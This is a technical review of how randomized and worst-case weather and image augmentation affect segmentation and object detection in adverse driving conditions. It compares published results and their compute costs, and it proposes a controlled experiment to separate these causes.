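A worst-case method is worth using only if it beats randomly sampled weather, so the baseline is how well random weather works on real photographs. Gerhardt, Salman and Broll (2025) ran the broadest test in *AWARE*, comparing 21 augmentation strategies on five segmentation networks with real driving photographs from several datasets. The strategies range from simple rain and fog overlays to GANs, diffusion models and general policies such as RandAugment. None of them searches for images on which the current model does worst. With Cityscapes as the only training data, the best strategy raised mIoU by 2.27 points. Adding labelled photographs from five other datasets raised it by 7.08 points, and the best augmentation then added only another 0.65.

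These figures are preliminary. The project page cites an article in the journal IEEE Access but gives no volume, page numbers or DOI for it, and it reports no uncertainty for the gains. The 2.27-point gain is also the best of 21 results, so some of it may be due to luck.

The study doesn't separate the effect of more diverse training data, which Gerhardt and colleagues credit for the 7.08 points, from the effect of real bad-weather photographs. The added datasets include ACDC and IDD-AW, which contain thousands of labelled photographs of real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The second stage trains on all six of the study's datasets, so its training data also include the roads and cameras of the test photographs. The drop from 2.27 to 0.65 therefore suggests that simulated weather is mainly useful when real bad-weather photographs are missing.

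### Rendered rain tested on real rain

Assion and colleagues tested weather effects one at a time, starting with DeepLabv3, a segmentation network trained on American street photographs from BDD100K. It scored 61.4 mIoU on BDD100K's validation set but 50.67 on ACDC's photographs of rain. They then made 35 altered versions of the same 1,820 daytime photographs, one for each of seven effects at five intensities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each version for another 30 epochs. The table gives the mIoU in real rain for four of the effects.

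| Training images | Level 1 (mildest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey sky and rain streaks | 51.68 | 52.09 | 51.41 | 52.02 | 51.62 |
| Sun glare and shadows | 51.20 | 50.78 | 50.93 | 51.31 | 50.68 |
| Dense fog | 50.71 | 50.24 | 50.47 | 50.15 | 49.30 |
| Streaks, wet road, lens drops and fog | 50.76 | 50.68 | 49.86 | 49.64 | 48.37 |

The best version gained 1.42 points. The 2.8% that Assion and colleagues report is the same gain relative to the starting score. The gain is probably overstated, because they chose the best of the 30 epochs by its score on the same rain photographs, and then the best of the 35 versions. Some of it could also come from the extra training, because they didn't train a copy for another 30 epochs on the unaltered photographs for comparison.

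The sun-glare images can serve as a rough control, since they went through the same procedure but show nothing like rain. Sun glare improved results by 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.1 for rain streaks. A grey sky alone added 0.2. The streaks themselves therefore seem to add a little under one point.

Surprisingly, the most complete imitation of rain did worst. Simpler renderers left out wet roads and drops on the lens, but adding these effects together with fog made almost no difference at the two mildest levels and lowered the score at the other three, by 2.3 points at the heaviest. A search for the highest loss would probably choose such settings often. However, each copy of the network trained only on altered images, and mixing in clear ones might have prevented some of the drop.

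### Does realism matter?

Gerhardt and colleagues report that methods that produced more realistic images trained worse models, and that aggressive changes of appearance worked better. Assion and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Across their 35 versions, mIoU in rain tended to be higher when the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the training images and ACDC's rain photographs was smaller, with a correlation of −0.77.

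The two studies may not be measuring the same thing. Gerhardt and colleagues say they computed their quality scores, which include FID and the structural similarity index, against the original images. An image that hardly differs from a clear original scores well on these measures but can teach the model little about rain. If they scored realism this way, their finding could simply mean that slight alterations don't help. Distance from images of real rain is a better measure of realism here.

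Even so, the correlation in the rain study depends heavily on the most extreme images. Dense fog and heavy composite rain were both far from ACDC's rain and bad for training. The sets with a grey sky, puddles, sun glare or rain streaks and the two mildest composites all have FID distances between 118 and 129, and within this group the sets closer to real rain did no better. The highest-intensity puddle images were the closest of all but reached only 50.84. FID can apparently help rule out ruined images, but it is a poor guide for choosing among reasonable ones.

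### Simple overlays against generated weather

Shapiro and colleagues compared their quick overlays with the much more elaborate images from their simulator, diffusion model and GAN. They used REIN, a segmentation model that keeps a large pretrained network fixed and trains small additions to it. The model had already trained on Cityscapes and on ACDC's clear photographs, so ACDC's roads and camera were not new to it. This makes the experiment less of a zero-shot test, but its gains are more specific to weather than those in a study that trains only on Cityscapes and tests on ACDC.

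All the versions in the table were trained on ACDC's clear photographs. The scores are mIoU on ACDC's validation photographs, and each experiment was run ten times.

| Added training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 |
| Simple overlays | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 |
| Overlays and generated weather | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 |
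| Real labelled bad weather | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 |

Adding generated weather to the overlays made almost no difference in fog and snow and slightly lowered the score in rain and at night. The full method still scores higher overall than the overlays, 76.48 against 75.86, because of its 3.5-point lead on clear photographs. On all the bad-weather photographs together, Shapiro and colleagues report that the full method raised the score only from 75.1 to 75.5. They confirmed their improvements with a significance test at the lenient 10% level, and they don't report the spread between runs.

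The overlays gave about 65% of the improvement that real photographs gave at night, 23% in rain, 15% in snow and none in fog. The low figure for snow makes sense because the overlays leave most of the ground bare. The fog result is harder to explain. The overlay haze doesn't thicken with distance, but there was also less to gain, because REIN had an mIoU above 83 in fog without any help, higher than in clear weather.

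The night result fits the earlier suggestion about dark skies. Zheng and colleagues' guided method darkened whole images and did poorly at night. The recipe here also darkens the upper half separately, which can make the sky darker than the road. Nobody has tested the recipe without that step, so we don't know how much the step contributes to the 2.8-point gain.

### Which weather helps which?

Shapiro and colleagues also added one kind of weather at a time when training an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names its class. Average precision (AP) is high when the detector finds most of the objects with few false or badly placed boxes. Here, AP is averaged over several thresholds for how much the predicted box must overlap the true one. They trained every version of the detector on ACDC's clear photographs plus the images named in the first column.

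| Added training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 44.60 | 31.86 | 21.76 | 39.78 |
| Real rain | 51.06 | 35.86 | 21.53 | 40.96 |
| Real night | 46.15 | 32.36 | 24.50 | 37.44 |
| Real snow | 51.35 | 34.18 | 21.78 | 44.48 |
| Generated fog | 46.45 | 32.13 | 20.34 | 37.38 |
| Generated rain | 47.15 | 31.85 | 21.79 | 38.15 |
| Generated night | 48.40 | 31.34 | 21.34 | 38.36 |

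For rain, night and snow, real photographs of the same condition helped most. In fog, real foggy photographs were the least helpful of the four, 6.75 points behind snowy ones. The objects in the photographs probably explain this more than the fog does. Shapiro and colleagues found that ACDC's foggy scenes contain far fewer difficult objects than its clear and night scenes, so a detector may learn less from them. The validation set also has only about 100 foggy photographs. For segmentation, Sakaridis and colleagues found that foggy photographs helped slightly more than rainy ones in fog, as expected.

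The type of generated weather hardly mattered. Generated night images gave the best score in fog, generated fog gave the best in rain, and generated rain gave the best at night. These differences are at most two points and could be noise. But if the detector were learning about particular kinds of weather from the generated images, generated rain should have helped most in rain, as real rain did. The images seem to act more as general variety in the training data. If so, searching for the hardest kind of generated weather would gain little.

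### Detectors trained on American roads

Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, tested three ways of making synthetic weather. They trained the detector YOLOv5 on BDD100K and added roughly 1,000 synthetic images each of fog, rain and snow. These images came from a renderer that uses estimated depth, a GAN, or style transfer, which gives a photograph the colours and textures of another picture. They tested the detector on DAWN, a separate collection of photographs taken in real bad weather. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over the object classes, multiplied by 100.

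| Training images | Colour changes, blur and MixUp? | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad weather | No | 50.6 | 47.8 | 47.2 |
| No bad weather | Yes | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Rendered weather added | Yes | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
| GAN weather added | Yes | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 |
| Style-transfer weather added | Yes | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 |
| Real bad weather added | Yes | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 |

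When the detector already trained with ordinary alterations such as MixUp, which blends two training photographs, adding the best synthetic weather raised its score by 0.2 points in fog, 0.6 in rain and 1.1 in snow. Weather generated by a GAN lowered the score in fog and rain. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the GAN changed the images too much, whereas style transfer left the objects easier to recognize.

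These differences are too small to rank the methods. There was only one model for each combination, and adding real rain, fog and snow lowered the rain score by 3.2 points, which is hard to explain except by chance or a mismatch between the datasets. The ordinary alterations together seem to have added 2.8 points in rain, which is suspiciously large given that each one applied to only 1% of the training images.

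The team also tried removing the weather from the test photographs before running the detector. All seven deraining methods lowered the mAP in rain. A cleaner picture evidently isn't always easier for a detector, so the better deraining that Zhai and colleagues achieved with adversarial rain may not improve detection.

Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, used a diffusion model that edits images from written instructions, such as a request for dense fog. They ran the experiment separately on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and on BDD100K photographs. They discarded edits in which objects had disappeared or the scene looked unrealistic, then replaced 60% of the clear CARLA training images and half of the clear BDD100K ones with edited images. The CARLA detectors were tested on simulated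 weather, and the BDD100K detectors on 250 real photographs from ACDC for each condition. The table shows the change in mAP, again multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Fog, simulated | Fog, real | Night, simulated | Night, real | Rain, simulated | Rain, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +14.6 | +2.0 | +16.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| YOLOv10, medium | +9.8 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −1.3 | +5.5 | −1.0 |
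| YOLOv10, nano | +8.9 | −2.1 | +7.1 | −1.0 | +7.6 | +0.4 |

Training with randomly sampled weather improved the two YOLO detectors by 5 to 12 points in simulated weather but gave no gain on real photographs. The real test is also harder because it moves the detectors from American roads to Swiss ones. Still, someone who had seen only the simulator results would have greatly overestimated the benefit on real photographs.

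Faster R-CNN improved in all four real conditions, including by 2.2 points in snow, but it improved more on clear BDD100K photographs, by 9.3 points. In Gurbindo and colleagues' own scores, the gap between clear and bad weather therefore widened in every condition, from 20.6 to 27.9 points in fog, although they write that the augmentation narrowed it. Either the edited images helped the detector in general, or the training run without them went badly.

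We can't tell which from their error margins, because these come from resampling the test photographs 1,000 times. They show how much the score depends on the choice of test images, but not how much it would vary if the detector were trained again. Even by these margins, the gain in fog is smaller than the combined standard deviation of 2.4 points, while the gain at night is more than four times its standard deviation.

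*FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that generated scenes improved driving models' perception and planning at night and in rain on nuScenes, a large driving dataset. The method keeps a diffusion model unchanged and uses a smaller network, trained on nuScenes, to steer that model towards the required road layout and objects. Because the smaller network was trained on the same dataset used for testing, the results don't show how well the generated weather works for a new place and camera.

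### Fog with a clear counterpart

The highest scores in real fog after training on simulated fog come from Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*. They trained small segmentation networks on Cityscapes photographs with rendered fog at three densities, from thin to thick. During this training, an extra branch in each network also learns to reconstruct the clear photograph from the foggy one. They remove the reconstruction part afterwards, but the branch still passes its features to the segmentation network.

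The version built on BiSeNetV2, a fast network for small computers, scored 53.5 on Foggy Zurich and 50.4 on Foggy Driving without training on any real fog. RefineNet without fog adaptation scored 34.6 and 44.3. CMAda3+, which learns from unlabelled photographs of real fog in Zurich, reached 46.8 and 49.8. The BiSeNetV2 version's lead on Foggy Zurich is large, but that set has only 40 photographs and there is no estimate of the uncertainty.

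The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the foggy images, because it doesn't include real-photograph results for a plain BiSeNetV2 or for one trained on the same fog without the extra branch. Leta and colleagues made this comparison only in simulated fog. In the densest fog, the plain network scored 54.2, a wider one trained on the same foggy images scored 56.9, and the full method scored 74.2. Removing only the reconstruction task lowered the average over the three densities from 75.4 to 66.7.

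Foggy images alone added just 2.7 points, even though the network was trained and tested on the same kind of fog. That gain is surprisingly small and makes the control look weak. The reconstruction result is more informative because the branch stayed in place and only its training changed. The reconstruction task resembles AutoJoin's denoising task for steering, which had a much smaller effect. Rendered weather makes this kind of training possible because every altered image has an exact clear counterpart, which real foggy photographs lack. A worst-case method could use the same pairs, so a fair comparison would give both the worst-case and randomized methods the reconstruction task.

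### What a worst-case method has to beat

On real photographs, training with randomly sampled weather typically adds zero to three points over the same network trained without it. A worst-case method that beats an unaugmented network by two points may therefore be no better than random weather from the same renderer. Ordinary colour changes and blur also belong in the comparison, since they produced most of YOLOv5's improvement in fog and rain.

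In the REIN results, the model trained with simple overlays still trailed the one trained on real labelled photographs by 2.2 points in fog, 2.8 in rain, 1.5 at night and 4.8 in snow. These gaps are a rough guide to the room left for improvement, not a strict limit, because ACDC has only 1,600 training photographs and simulation can produce many more images. But a search over the same overlays would have to do remarkably well to close them, especially in snow. Weaker networks, such as the PSPNet in the previous section, have more room to improve, but they also gain more from almost any augmentation.

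Training on random weather may even protect a model against some of the weather that an adversarial search would find. In *Distracting Downpour* (2023), training on randomly placed snow improved optical flow, the estimation of how each pixel moves between two video frames, and made the model more resistant to snow optimised to mislead it. The optimised snow was simulated, so this result doesn't measure accuracy in real snow. It does suggest that an adversarial search is useful only if it finds weather that random sampling doesn't already prepare the model for.

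Detecting differences this small also requires repeated training runs. Suppose the mIoU varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. With ten runs of each method, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.22 points, so a half-point advantage for the search would be just detectable. With one run of each, the standard error would be 0.7 points, which is too large to detect the same advantage reliably.

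## How much of a gain comes from compute, diversity or the training recipe?

Repeated runs show whether a difference between two methods is larger than chance would explain, but they don't show what caused it. A worst-case method may win because its model got more computing time, because its images were more varied, or because its loss or normalisation was better. Computing time is the easiest to check. Wang and colleagues timed four kinds of training for a ResNet18 on ImageNet, using a single graphics processor (GPU). The last two columns are calculated from those times for 90 epochs, the number used in their experiments.

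| Training | Seconds per epoch | Hours for 90 epochs | Epochs in AugMax's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,669 | 67 | 178 |
| AugMix | 3,622 | 91 | 131 |
| AugMax | 5,264 | 132 | 90 |
| Adversarial pixel noise | 37,162 | 929 | 13 |

AugMax beat AugMix by 0.43 points on ImageNet-C when both trained for 90 epochs. AugMix could have trained for 131 epochs in the time AugMax took. Wang and colleagues don't report such a run, so it is unclear how much of the 0.43-point gain would remain if AugMix had the same training time.

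The longer run would also need a stretched learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and Wang and colleagues cut it to a tenth after 30 epochs and again after 60. If AugMix trained for another 41 epochs at the final rate, its weights would change very little. Moving the cuts to epochs 44 and 87 would make better use of the extra epochs.

### Equal epochs, equal time and equal passes

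With equal epochs, both models see every photograph equally often and make the same number of updates, but the comparison ignores the extra computation used by the search. Equal training time is the control that matters to someone with one machine and a deadline, but the result depends on that machine and on how efficient each method's code is. Counting forward and backward passes through the network avoids this problem, but it leaves out the computation needed to alter the images, which can be substantial for physically rendered rain.

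Arithmetic and training time can give very different measures of the extra compute a method uses. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, put the arithmetic for AugMix at three times that of ordinary training and for AugMax at eight times. The figure for AugMax presumably counts the three images in its loss plus up to five search steps. But in Wang and colleagues' timings, AugMix took only 1.4 times as long as ordinary training and AugMax 2.0 times. In ordinary training, the GPU probably spends much of its time waiting for photographs to load, so extra passes add less time than their arithmetic suggests. AugMax's stopping rule also ends many searches early.

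| What AugMix gets as much of as AugMax | Epochs for AugMix |
|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 |
| Time on Wang and colleagues' machine | 131 |
| Passes, if the average search takes two steps | 150 |
| Passes, if every search takes five steps | 240 |

A randomized method could also spend its extra passes on several altered copies of each photograph instead of more epochs.

### Several copies of each photograph

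Adversarial AutoAugment, the method with a controller network that earns a reward for raising the loss, trains on eight differently altered copies of every image. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes 1,280 GPU-hours for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 160 for training with AutoAugment's finished policy. They list both as taking one day, because more GPUs can process the copies side by side. Equal time can therefore hide an eightfold difference in computation. (AutoAugment is still much more expensive overall if one counts the search for its policy.)

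Müller and Hutter criticised comparisons of this kind. They tested TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength, with the same eight copies and training settings. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Test | Adversarial AutoAugment, eight copies | TrivialAugment, eight copies | TrivialAugment, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 98.10 | 98.04 | 97.46 |
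| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake | 98.15 | 98.12 | 98.21 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 84.51 | 84.62 | 84.33 |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake | 85.90 | 86.02 | 86.19 |

When Adversarial AutoAugment and TrivialAugment use the same number of augmented copies of each image, their results never differ by more than 0.12 points, which is within the reported margins. On CIFAR-10 with the Wide-ResNet, Adversarial AutoAugment gains 0.64 points over ordinary one-copy TrivialAugment, but the extra copies alone account for 0.58 of those points. On Shake-Shake, a different network, the extra copies gave no advantage. The one-copy version did slightly better with a third of the training passes (1,600 epochs with one copy versus 600 epochs with eight).

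Tuning an augmentation method also takes compute. Müller and Hutter tried all 90 combinations of RandAugment's two settings on CIFAR-10, then trained a final model with the best one. RandAugment reached 96.42% accuracy after these 91 training runs, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62% after one. They recommend comparing methods with the same training setup, budget and set of operations, and reporting confidence intervals.

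On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues' own breakdown is kinder to the adversarial search. They trained a ResNet-50 in four ways.

| Training | Error on clean ImageNet | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, standard augmentation | 23.69 | |
| Eight copies, standard augmentation, new learning-rate schedule | 22.70 | 0.99 |
| Eight copies, random policies | 21.68 | 1.02 |
| Eight copies, adversarial policies | 20.60 | 1.08 |

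The total improvement came in roughly equal parts from the extra copies and new schedule, random variety, and the adversarial controller. A 1.08-point gain on a large dataset with the same number of copies is evidence for model-guided augmentation. Müller and Hutter's comparison with equal copies covers only the CIFAR datasets, so it doesn't contradict this result.

But the gain probably doesn't depend on finding the current model's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues saved the sequence of policies from the ResNet-50 run and used it to train other networks. ResNet-50-D, a slightly different network, had an error of 22.84% with standard augmentation, 20.20% with the saved policies and 20.00% with a live search. The much deeper ResNet-200 had 21.52%, 19.05% and 18.68%. The saved policies weren't adapted to the new networks' mistakes, yet they kept 93% and 87% of the live search's improvement over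 standard augmentation. They do preserve the gradual increase in strength over training, which a random method could copy without any search.

The saved policies worked less well when transferred to another dataset. On CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet had an error of 2.45% with the ImageNet policies and 1.90% with the CIFAR-10 policies, although part of that difference may come from the move from large photographs to tiny ones.

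### Random waves instead of a search

Vaish and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative to AugMax called AFA (Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation). It adds a striped pattern, a sine wave running across the image, to each colour channel. If $x_c(u,v)$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $(u,v)$, the new value is

$$x'_c=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_c+\sigma_c A_{f,\omega}\big),\qquad A_{f,\omega}(u,v)=R\sin\!\big(2\pi f(u\cos\omega+v\sin\omega-\pi/4)\big).$$

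The method draws the frequency $f$ and direction $\omega$ uniformly at random for each channel. The constant $R$ scales the wave so that its squared values add up to one, and clipping keeps the result within the valid range. The strength $\sigma_c$ follows an exponential distribution, so many waves are weak and a few are strong. With a mean of 10, about one in twenty is stronger than 30. On a 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR photograph, a strength of 10 typically changes a pixel by 10/32 of the brightness range, or about 80 levels out of 255.

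AFA is randomized augmentation with some very hard images, in this report's terms, because it doesn't search for the wave with the highest loss. Vaish and colleagues nevertheless call these images adversarial. AFA does borrow AugMax's use of a separate label loss for such images and separate batch statistics for them in a DuBIN layer.

The next table shows ImageNet results for a ResNet18. "Arithmetic" is relative to ordinary training.

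| Training | Consistency loss? | Arithmetic | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Yes | 3× | 65.2 | 31.5 |
| AugMix and AugMax | Yes | 8× | 66.5 | 36.5 |
| AugMix and AFA | Yes | Not reported | 65.0 | 36.8 |
| AugMix and AFA | No | 2× | 68.1 | 41.1 |
| PRIME | No | 1× | 66.0 | 43.6 |
| PRIME and AFA | No | 2× | 67.2 | 47.2 |

With the same consistency loss, random waves did as well as AugMax's search. Dropping that loss raised corruption accuracy by 4.3 points, so most of AFA's 4.6-point lead over AugMax comes from the change of loss. (Vaish and colleagues give the lead as 4.1 points in their text, which doesn't match their scores.) The effect of the loss was different with a larger network, ResNet-50, where AugMix and AFA scored 50.6 with the consistency loss and 49.1 without it.

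AFA's normalisation may matter as well. Without AugMix, ordinary training scored 32.9 on ImageNet-C, and mixing AFA's waves into the ordinary training stream raised this only to 33.3. Giving the images with added waves their own normalisation statistics and loss term raised it to 35.9. That version also makes twice as many passes, so the extra gain could come from the normalisation, the loss or the compute.

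The corruption studies discussed earlier did not compare AugMax with PRIME, but these results come close to doing so. PRIME, which chooses its alterations at random, beat AugMax by 7.1 points with an eighth of the computation. The networks differ in their normalisation, but AugMax's method, DuBIN, is unlikely to have lowered its score that much, since Wang and colleagues found that DuBIN helped.

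The baselines show how much a training recipe can change a result. On ImageNet-C, AugMax beats AugMix by 0.43 points in Wang and colleagues' study and by 5.0 in Vaish and colleagues', though the network should be the same. On CIFAR-10-C, Vaish and colleagues probably copied their AugMax figure from Wang and colleagues, since the two are identical, but their AugMix model scored three points lower than Wang and colleagues' did. AugMax's lead is therefore 3.9 points in Vaish and colleagues' table instead of 0.87.

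### More operations, wider ranges and more views

A method can also perform better because its training images are more varied, whether or not it searches. Müller and Hutter measured three sources of this variety on clean CIFAR images, always using TrivialAugment's random sampling.

The number of operations had little effect on accuracy. Removing four of RandAugment's 14 operations at random hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-10. A longer list that included blur and upside-down flips lowered accuracy from 97.46% to 97.24%. More operations presumably help only if they resemble something in the test images.

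Wider strength ranges made a bigger difference. They allow rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of the usual 30, and can darken images almost to black. On CIFAR-100, the wide ranges raised a large Wide-ResNet's accuracy from 83.54% to 84.33%, which is more than the 0.44 points by which TrivialAugment beat RandAugment with the same operations and ranges. A smaller Wide-ResNet gained nothing, so the best range seems to depend on network size.

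Müller and Hutter also trained at the maximum strength only, a crude imitation of always choosing the hardest setting. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy from 83.54% with the full range of strengths to 82.98%. With half the strengths at zero and half at the maximum, accuracy was 83.46%. They conclude that a mixture of weak and strong alterations matters. On photographs of house numbers, using the maximum alone worked slightly better, perhaps because even extreme colour changes leave a digit readable.

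The third source of gain is the number of altered copies of each photograph. Blaas and colleagues found that a second random copy raised the gain over their baseline from 0.5 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.3 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues tried between 2 and 32 copies with their adversarial policies, and accuracy stopped improving much after eight.

Worst-case selection tends to reduce this variety. Suppose strengths are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and a stronger alteration always has a higher loss. If the method keeps the worst of $k$ draws, the kept strength is below $s$ only if all $k$ draws are, which has probability $s^k$.

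| Selection | Share of images below half strength | Average strength |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 50% | 0.50 |
| Worst of 4 | 6% | 0.80 |
| Worst of 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |

Choosing the worst image also narrows the mix of operations. If one of ten equally likely operations always gives the highest loss, it appears in 10% of random draws but in 34% of the images chosen as the worst of four. Blaas and colleagues' exact search was an extreme case, in which three operations made up more than half of the choices. They also noticed that models trained with it overfitted the training data, and suggest that the hardest augmentations had moved the training images too far from real ones.

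Worst-case search can widen coverage when hard cases are rare. If one draw in a hundred is a combination the model can't handle, random augmentation trains on it 1% of the time, while choosing the worst of 10 draws trains on it nearly 10% of the time. Whether this outweighs the narrowing depends on whether such combinations occur on real roads.

When loss rises with augmentation strength, a random method can reproduce worst-of-$k$ selection without running the model to compare candidates. It draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses the strength $u^{1/k}$, which has exactly the same distribution as the largest of $k$ such draws. With $k=4$, a draw of 0.5 becomes a strength of 0.84. Fog density nearly meets the condition that loss rises with strength, because segmentation models lose accuracy steadily as simulated fog thickens. If random fog with densities drawn this way does as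 well as worst-of-$k$ fog, the benefit comes from training on denser fog, and the search is unnecessary. None of the studies discussed here includes this control.

### Pretraining, data balancing and consistency

The training recipe includes everything else that affects the result, such as the network's starting weights, the sampling of photographs and the loss. In *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied these for a competition in which a model has to label ten classes in images from fixed outdoor cameras. The training set has 513 scenes and the test set 38, each with clear and degraded pictures. The table shows mIoU on a validation set of 103 scenes as they added one component after another.

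| Training | Validation mIoU |
|---|---|
| Clear pictures only | 59.3 |
| Real degraded pictures only | 61.2 |
| Both | 62.9 |
| Both, starting from weights pretrained on ADE20K | 65.0 |
| The same, with equal sampling of scenes | 65.7 |
| The same, with simulated weather | 66.4 |

Pretraining on ADE20K, a general segmentation dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, added 2.1 points, three times as much as simulated weather. Balancing the scenes added as much as simulated weather without altering any images. Some scenes have 15 pictures and others more than 600, so if every picture is equally likely to be picked, the largest scenes have 40 times the influence of the smallest. Xu and colleagues balance the scenes by picking a scene first and then one of its pictures.

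These contributions are less certain than they look in the table. Xu and colleagues also added small modules to the network that rescale its internal features. A separate table shows the score rising from 62.9 without these modules to 65.7 with them in two stages of the network and 66.4 with them in all four. The same three scores are reported for the data changes, and they can't measure both unless several changes were made at once. The test score also stayed at 59.9 in the last step, from 65.7 to 66.4, so the study gives no evidence that simulated weather or the extra modules helped on new scenes.

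The augmentation simulates blur in 29% of altered images, darkness in 26%, snow and haze in 16% each and glare in 13%, to match their frequencies in the test set. A worst-case method can't use these frequencies, so a comparison on this test set would unfairly favor randomized augmentation.

The share of altered images also mattered. Xu and colleagues simulate weather only on clear images, and altering half of them gave the 66.4. Altering all of them gave 64.5, lower than the score with no simulated weather. A worst-case method that alters every clear image could therefore score lower than a randomized one that alters only half, even if its search works perfectly. Both methods should use the same share of unaltered images.

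Consistency losses clearly helped AugMix on CIFAR-10-C but lowered the score here. Xu and colleagues tried to make the network's features agree between the clear and degraded pictures of a scene, and every version did worse than the ordinary label loss. This may be because the paired pictures were taken at different moments, so people and cars may have moved between them, whereas AugMix's pairs are copies of the same photograph. A consistency loss can add or subtract several points depending on the data and the network, so when only one method in a comparison uses it, the result is little evidence about how that method chooses its images.

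The choice of network mattered more than any component in the table. SegFormer-B5, with 82 million weights, also reached 65.7 on the validation scenes but only 49.9 on the test scenes, ten points below Xu and colleagues' much smaller model. These figures are rough, since there were 38 test scenes and more than 45 configurations were tried. The method also averages its predictions over several pictures of the same scene in different weather, which a moving car can't do.

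### Does augmentation still help large pretrained models?

The largest recent gains on ACDC have come from pretraining. DINOv2 is a network that learned general image features from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. Rein, which Shapiro and colleagues used in their weather experiments, adapts such a network to segmentation. *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) reports zero-shot ACDC scores for Rein and for SET, another method of adapting the same network, both trained on Cityscapes. The first two rows repeat earlier results for comparison.

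| Model trained on Cityscapes | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, ordinary training | 38.4 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 20.6 |
| PSPNet, guided augmentation | 48.6 | 34.5 | 29.9 | 9.2 |
| DINOv2 with Rein | 79.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 55.9 |
| DINOv2 with SET | 80.1 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 57.3 |

The teams may have used different ACDC photographs, but that can't explain differences of 30 to 45 points. No augmentation method discussed so far produces a difference nearly that large. Even the choice between Rein and SET changes the score by up to three points, as much as simulated weather typically adds. *Mamba as a Bridge* adds a second pretrained network, trained on captioned pictures, and gains another 3.8 points over SET in rain.

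DINOv2's pretraining pictures very probably include fog, snow and night scenes, so the test is zero-shot only in the sense that the models weren't trained on ACDC photographs. Pretraining may help partly by adding a very large and realistic variety of images, which would fit Gerhardt and colleagues' finding that labelled photographs from more datasets helped far more than augmentation.

Most of the gain seems to come from the pretrained features. In *FisherTune* (2025), retraining all 304 million weights of a large DINOv2 network on Cityscapes gave an mIoU of 63.7 on BDD100K, and leaving those weights frozen gave 63.3. But a large pretrained model alone isn't enough. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tests models that recognize classes from their written names. CAT-Seg, one of the stronger ones, scored 48.5 on ACDC, and ClearCLIP, which has no segmentation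 training, scored 26.7. This task is different and harder, so the scores aren't comparable with Rein's.

Few studies have tested whether augmentation still helps such models. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, calls augmentation essential for models that must work in unfamiliar conditions, but much of the work behind that view predates these backbones. The best direct evidence is Shapiro and colleagues' experiment, in which simple overlays helped a Rein model at night, slightly in rain and snow, and not at all in fog. Their model had already trained on clear ACDC photographs, so the gains could be different for a model trained only on Cityscapes. Still, night is the most promising condition in which to look for a benefit, since the DINOv2 models in the table are weakest there.

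The kind of augmentation will probably still matter. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) compares several methods trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC. Two of them, StyleMix and ISSA, add variety without adversarial search. StyleMix, which blends the content and style of two images, lowered the score in all four conditions, while ISSA, which exchanges styles among the training images, raised it in all four.

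There seems to be no published zero-shot test of worst-case augmentation on a DINOv2 model. With ordinary backbones, a search might find fog that the model handles badly, but there is much less of it to find when the model already scores 80 in real fog.

### An experiment that separates the causes

An experiment could measure the effect of the search directly by training one segmentation network on Cityscapes with three ways of choosing how to mix the images and two kinds of normalisation. Every version would use the same operations, such as colour changes, blur and rendered fog, rain and darkness. The experiment would leave out rotations and shifts so that the pixel labels stay correct.

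For each photograph, the program picks three augmentation chains at random, as AugMix does. It then sets the chain weights and the blend with the original photograph in one of three ways.

1. Random mixing draws one set of values.
2. Worst-of-4 mixing draws four sets and keeps the one with the highest loss.
3. Gradient-chosen mixing starts from one random set and takes three gradient steps towards a higher loss.

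All three then train on both the clear photograph and the mixed one, with the same label loss and no consistency term. In the versions with ordinary normalisation, clear and mixed images share batch statistics. The other versions use a split layer such as DuBIN to keep separate statistics for each, and every split network uses the clear-image statistics at test time.

We can match compute by counting a forward pass as one unit. A backward pass that updates the weights takes about two units, and one that only computes gradients for the pixels takes about one. Training on two images therefore takes about six units.

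| Mixing | Search | Training | Total per photograph | Epochs for 960 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 6 | 6 | 160 |
| Worst of 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 96 |
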